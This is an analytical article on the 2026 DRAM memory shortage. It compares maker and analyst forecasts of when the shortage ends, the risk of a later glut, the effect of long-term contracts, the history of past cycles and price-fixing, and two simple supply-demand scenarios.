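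In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters, until the spring or summer of 2027.

This can't mean that the makers' total output will fall that much, because SK hynix and Samsung both expected to ship at least 15% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. If the three largest makers all cut shipments by even 30%, the world would lose about a quarter of its DRAM, and there was no sign of anything like that.

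The cuts most likely apply to particular buyers, probably module makers and others without long-term agreements. A maker can increase its output and still sharply cut supply to these buyers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a maker ships 100 units, 70 to customers with agreements and 30 to everyone else. If it raises output to 115 but cuts the second group's supply by 40%, to 18, customers with agreements get 97 units, 39% more than before. Han's sources and the makers could therefore both be right.

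ID1 will probably supply little memory to buyers in the smaller group. If Micron divided that fab's 90,000 wafers a month in the same proportions as its production costs in the May 2026 quarter, PCs and phones would get about 21,000. That is 1.1% of the world's expected DRAM capacity at the end of 2029, or enough for around 2 million PCs a month. Large PC and phone makers with agreements would probably take most of that, leaving module makers to compete for the rest.

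## When could the shortage end, and could a glut follow?

By early December 2026, the big memory makers expected the shortage to last at least through 2028, while the research firm TrendForce expected DRAM prices to start falling at the beginning of 2028. Both expected DRAM to stay short in 2027, so they disagreed mainly about 2028 and later, when the new fabs start volume production.

### How the expected end moved back

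MarketBeat (2025) reported that in December 2025 Micron expected supply to stay well short of demand through and beyond 2026. In February 2026, the reseller Circular Technology expected the shortage to last at least through the first half of 2027. In April, Gartner (2026) also forecast that the shortage would extend into 2027.

In June, Micron extended its forecast for the shortage beyond 2027. It expected supply to improve gradually in 2028 but could not see when supply would catch up with demand (Micron, *MU 3Q26 transcript*, 2026). On July 30, Samsung forecast that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). By the end of September, Micron's chief executive was calling 2027 and 2028 "much tighter" (Ehsan, *Micron Blew Past Estimates*, 2026). In October, Micron's technology chief, Scott DeBoer, said, "We actually do not see a time when it comes into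 balance" (EconoTimes).

Micron's forecasts gave only an earliest possible end to the shortage, such as "beyond 2026," so they were hard to get wrong. Even so, the company pushed that date back by about two years in a little over nine months.

The main reason was demand. Micron did not delay its Boise fabs in that time, and its Korean rivals brought several projects forward. But forecasters repeatedly underestimated what customers would pay. In May, TrendForce (2026) raised its estimate of the 2026 memory market from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion, mainly because of AI agents. Its November figures imply a market of about $1 trillion.

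Samsung and Micron were both selling long-term contracts when they made these forecasts. Samsung gave its forecast on the same call where it described moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Micron was already negotiating 2028 supply when it said 2028 would be tight.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker and large memory buyer, has made a similar forecast. It said shortages might persist through the second half of 2028 and reported lead times above 40 weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Predicting a long shortage helps the company justify its own price increases, but because it has to buy memory, it has less to gain than Micron from forecasts that push memory prices up.

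### What independent researchers expected

Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, was more optimistic. In September it expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grew, and it saw a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*).

TrendForce revised its outlook during the autumn. In July, its *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimated that DRAM supply was 1% to 2% short of demand in 2026 and forecast a wider gap and rising prices in 2027. On November 18, TrendForce forecast that quarterly price increases would shrink during 2027, from 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, those increases would raise prices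 by 8% to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

Nine days later, TrendForce published two scenarios. In its base case, conventional DRAM prices may level off in the second half of 2027, and contract prices for all DRAM fall from the first quarter of 2028, as server sales grow more slowly and supply keeps expanding. In its bear case, server makers cut orders, companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. The fullest account is すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

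The change began when some Chinese cloud companies started cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM outside their long-term agreements. North American companies quickly bought what they gave up. TrendForce also cited concerns that the US midterm elections might slow data center construction, that Nvidia might change how it helps finance smaller AI cloud companies, and that new US export rules might reduce Asian demand. It was not yet clear how much any of this would affect demand, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

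*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) compares the new forecast with the makers' own. The difference matters less than it seems for anyone buying memory in 2027, because prices would still be high even if they stopped rising. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and in August TrendForce expected them to rise about another 270% in 2026. If so, they would end 2026 at about six times their mid-2025 level.

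TrendForce has reduced its forecast but still expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. If the industry ships 22% more bits, as Micron expects, the average price per bit will be about 39% higher than in 2026. Much of that increase would come from price rises that had already happened by the end of 2026.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What the forecaster gains |
|---|---|---|---|
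| December 2025 | Micron | Short through and beyond 2026 | Longer contracts at higher prices |
| February 2026 | Circular Technology | Short at least through the first half of 2027 | Customers who buy from its stock now |
| April 2026 | Gartner | Shortage extends into 2027 | Sells research, no direct stake in prices |
| June 2026 | Micron | Tight beyond 2027 | Longer contracts at higher prices |
| July 2026 | Samsung | Worse in 2027, lasting through 2028 | Binding multi-year agreements |
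| September 2026 | Sigmaintell | Gap narrows in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | Sells research, no direct stake in prices |
| September to November 2026 | Micron | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026, no end in sight | Better terms for 2028 supply |
| October 2026 | SK hynix | Short until 2030 | Longer contracts at higher prices |
| November 2026 | Counterpoint | Prices stabilize around mid-2027 | Sells research, no direct stake in prices |
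| November 2026 | TrendForce | Prices level off in late 2027, fall from early 2028 | Sells research, no direct stake in prices |
| November 2026 | Hewlett Packard Enterprise | May last through the second half of 2028 | Easier to justify higher server prices |

### The case for a glut

A rally in memory shares stalled in July as investors considered whether spending on AI could lead to an oversupply of DRAM, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

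Part of the argument for a glut is that the new fabs will open at about the same time, because all the makers saw the same high prices and ordered them at about the same time. Most of Micron's extra spending is for cleanrooms that open from late 2028, close to the dates for several Korean projects. When a company orders a building, it cannot know how much of its rivals' new space will be full of machines by the time its own opens.

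The outlook for NAND shows how quickly a shortage can ease. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reported that Micron's NAND prices rose by around 30% in the quarter that ended in early September 2026. By late November, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for all NAND products to fall from the second quarter. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reported that supply was set to grow by 25% to 30% in 2027, and that Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for solid-state drives by more than North American companies had added.

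DRAM could follow NAND, but probably not as soon. NAND makers can add bits by stacking more layers, and DRAM makers have no equivalent yet. The NAND market also has a large Chinese competitor, YMTC. 권 reported that YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK hynix, and that TrendForce thought it was becoming more flexible on price.

China's CXMT could eventually put similar pressure on DRAM prices. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that CXMT's output would grow much faster than the industry average, although its capacity would grow more slowly until it finished new plants. Those plants are due to add most of their capacity by late 2028, so they could worsen a glut if they open on time.

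Demand may also be smaller than it looks. In November, Kota Nosaka, the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were getting about half the DRAM they asked for. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's estimate that supply was only 1% to 2% short. Part of the difference is probably one of definition, since TrendForce may not count customers who give up at high prices.

But buyers who expect to get half of what they order also have a reason to order twice what they need. Suppose a company needs 100 units and orders 70 from each of the three big makers, for a total of 210. When supply improves and the company gets its 100, it cancels the other 110, although nobody is using less memory. The makers' long-term agreements discourage this for the volumes they cover, but a customer can still exaggerate its other orders.

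The biggest risk is that AI companies will spend less. In August TrendForce forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Between 2026 and 2027, their memory spending would more than double, from $93 to $202, while spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95.

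That would be an odd way to build data centers, because memory is useless without processors, buildings and power. Part of the forecast is probably wrong. Cloud companies could raise their budgets further, buy less memory, or pay less for it. Some already had negative free cash flow by July, which limits how much more they can spend from their earnings.

### The boom and bust of 2017 to 2019

The boom before the pandemic also began with a shortage and strong orders from cloud companies. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs rose from about $3 in mid-2016 to $8.19 in September 2018. DRAM prices rose 47% in 2017, the largest increase in 30 years, according to a law firm cited in TechPowerUp's *Samsung, Micron, and Hynix Accused of DRAM Price Fixing*.

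Makers responded by spending more. Micron's spending on buildings and machines, before subsidies and partners' contributions, rose from $4.7 billion in its 2017 financial year to $8.9 billion in 2018. Then the cloud companies, which had bought more than they needed, paused buying to use up their stocks. By the end of 2019 the same DDR4 chip cost $2.81, 66% less than about 15 months earlier.

Micron's spending kept rising, to $9.8 billion in the 2019 financial year, while its revenue fell by 23%. It had committed to much of that spending before prices began to fall. Its spending had jumped about a year after prices started rising, and it peaked in the year after prices did.

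DRAM prices fell in 2019 even though the world bought more DRAM, measured in bits, than in 2018. The increase was smaller than makers had planned for. Prices could likewise fall a long way in 2028 even if AI companies are still buying more memory every year.

In the earlier cycle, prices rose for about 27 months. If the current rise began in September 2025, when retail prices started climbing sharply, and lasts as long, prices would peak around December 2027. That is very close to TrendForce's base case, but one earlier cycle is weak evidence for a date.

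There are good reasons to expect a longer boom this time. In 2017 Samsung was just opening a huge new fab at Pyeongtaek, and other makers had space for more machines, whereas in late 2025 the industry was short of cleanrooms.

The same comparison suggests the bust could be worse. Before the current boom, the largest quarterly price increases were around 35%, according to TrendForce, but prices jumped by 53% to 58% in the last quarter of 2025. Micron's annual spending roughly doubled between 2017 and 2019, but it is on course to rise more than three and a half times between 2025 and 2027.

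### Have long contracts ended the cycle?

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, argues that AI has made memory permanently more valuable. "The value of memory, that equation has totally changed," he told CNBC in August (Dina, 2026, *Micron is spending $10bn on a memory research lab*). TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) makes the more modest claim that long-term agreements could moderate price swings.

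The agreements are larger and firmer than those in past booms. SK hynix told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold through 2029, counting agreements still under negotiation. If demand falls, customers with take-or-pay contracts will still have to pay, which should protect the makers' revenue for a while.

But the contracts push any fall in demand onto the memory that makers sell without contracts. Suppose a maker produces 100 units and has sold 60 under fixed contracts. If its customers want only 90, the whole drop of 10 falls on the other 40, so demand for those shrinks by 25%. Prices outside the contracts could then fall faster than in an ordinary slump. PC makers and module makers without agreements, who suffered most in the shortage, would be the first to benefit. The Chinese cloud companies made their cuts in this part of the market.

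A deep enough slump could also push buyers to try to get out of their contracts. The deposits and other commitments behind Micron's agreements cover only about 21% of the contracted sales. Solar panel makers signed similar take-or-pay contracts for silicon in the 2000s, and many renegotiated or defaulted when the price collapsed. Cloud companies are much richer than those firms were, but memory makers will want to sell to them again and may prefer renegotiating to suing.

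Contracts can also lead to more supply. Micron has cited its agreements as a reason for spending more on construction, and its rivals are signing agreements too. If several makers build for the same expected growth in AI, their contracts will have contributed to any glut that follows.

Slower technical progress also offers less protection against a glut than it first appears to. Smaller gains from newer nodes make an accidental surplus less likely in the short run, but they also force makers to get more of their growth from new buildings, which they must commit to years in advance. In past downturns a maker could postpone a node conversion within months, but it can't easily undo a finished $25 billion fab.

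So the old cycle has probably slowed, and the agreements may make its next downturn milder. Fortune similarly wrote in June that AI had greatly altered the cycle, though it may not have ended it.

### What the fall in chip shares shows

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost about a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

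The fall shows that investors had become less confident about future profits, but it does not show that customers were buying less memory. Dina noted that Micron's shares had already fallen 29% in July, their worst month since 2002. But in the quarter that included July, Micron's DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage and it shipped more bits than in the previous quarter.

Share prices can still give an early warning. In 2018 Micron's shares peaked in late spring, about four months before DRAM contract prices did. Falling share prices can also reduce demand, because some AI companies pay for data centers by selling shares or borrowing, and both are harder when investors are nervous.

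Samsung played down that risk. One of its executives, Kim Yong-kwan, told a Morgan Stanley conference on November 18 that the smaller AI cloud companies, which rely most on outside money, made up only about 8% of the market. That share is several times TrendForce's estimate of the DRAM shortfall in 2026. If those companies bought a similar share of DRAM and half of them stopped buying, the lost demand alone could close a shortfall of a few percent.

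TrendForce's more cautious forecast adds little to the evidence from share prices, because it rests partly on the same worries about politics and financing. Orders and chip prices are more direct evidence, and for DRAM they had weakened only slightly by the end of November. On November 27 the spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 0.95% to $42.71, still far above the July contract price of $24.

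### Are makers holding back supply?

In June 2026, 17 American consumers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. According to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies have restricted supply together since 2022, used HBM as a pretext for cutting production of conventional DRAM, and driven prices up by about 700% in four years. They want the court to stop the alleged coordination and award triple damages.

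According to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026), the complaint calls the companies' behavior contrary to "all economic and business logic" and cites as an example Micron's closing of Crucial when consumer memory was at its most profitable. The companies say they are expanding supply with new fabs and production lines. They are, but that does not fully answer the charge, which is about what they did before the new fabs.

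DRAM makers have fixed prices before. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to colluding between 1998 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. A related civil suit ended in a $345 million settlement in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

In late 2017, China's economic regulator began looking into possible price fixing during that year's memory boom, as KitGuru's *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron accused of DRAM price fixing* reported, but it announced no penalty. In 2020, a judge dismissed an American class action over the same boom, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The appeals court found that each maker following its own interest could explain their similar behavior just as well as an agreement could. American law forbids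 companies from agreeing to limit supply, but allows them to reach the same decision separately.

The makers have a strong interest in limiting supply, even without an agreement. Micron has about a fifth of the DRAM market, so if it made 1% more, world supply would rise by about 0.2%. At its gross margin of 87%, the extra sales would add profit equal to about 0.87% of its revenue. If a 1% increase in world supply lowers prices by more than about 4%, Micron would lose more on its other sales than it gained. Prices could easily be that sensitive in a severe shortage.

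Memory makers had a motive to hold back existing capacity in 2026, but there is little sign of the idle machines or growing stocks of unsold chips that would have resulted. Han reported in October that manufacturers continued to restrict shipments, but SK hynix and Samsung were both planning to ship more DRAM that quarter, so they were probably rationing only some buyers.

Advance HBM contracts and the wish to keep Nvidia as a customer are enough to explain the shift to HBM, though it looks more suspicious because conventional DRAM was earning more per wafer by 2026.

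The charge is most plausible for the years before the shortage. All three makers cut back between 2022 and 2024, but each was losing money or expecting weak demand, which is enough to explain the cuts. The court would need evidence of an agreement, such as messages or meetings, to conclude that they coordinated the cuts.

### Two scenarios

How long the shortage lasts depends mostly on how fast demand grows. A simple calculation shows this by comparing two demand scenarios with the same supply. In both, DRAM output grows by 22% in 2027 and again in 2028, in line with Micron's forecast for the industry, and by 30% a year after that. Growth of 30% would take about 14% more wafers and 14% more bits per wafer each year, which is optimistic but possible if makers fill most of the cleanrooms they have announced.

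Both scenarios start in 2026 with supply at 100 and demand at 102, a gap at the top of TrendForce's range. Demand grows by 25% in 2027. It continues to grow at that rate in one scenario and slows to 15% a year from 2028 in the other, as it might if cloud companies raised their budgets more slowly.

| Year | Supply | Demand, steady growth | Balance | Demand, slower growth | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
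| 2026 | 100 | 102 | 2% short | 102 | 2% short |
| 2027 | 122 | 128 | 4% short | 128 | 4% short |
| 2028 | 149 | 159 | 7% short | 147 | 2% over |
| 2029 | 193 | 199 | 3% short | 169 | 15% over |
| 2030 | 252 | 249 | 1% over | 194 | 30% over |

If demand grows steadily, supply catches up in 2030, the year SK hynix gave. Slower growth lets supply catch up in 2028, as in TrendForce's base case, and leads to a serious glut in 2029. The makers and TrendForce could therefore agree about every fab and still give dates two years apart because they expect different demand.

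The catch-up date also depends on the size of the 2026 shortage, which nobody knows well. If supply was 10% short that year and the same growth rates continued, it would catch up in 2029 with slower demand growth and in 2032 with steady demand growth. If demand grew by 30% a year, supply would never catch up at these rates.

The surpluses in the last column would not get that large, because falling prices would encourage people to buy more memory and makers would stop installing machines. But if prices fall in mid-2028, makers will already have paid for many of the machines due that year, and running installed machines usually makes more sense than leaving them idle.
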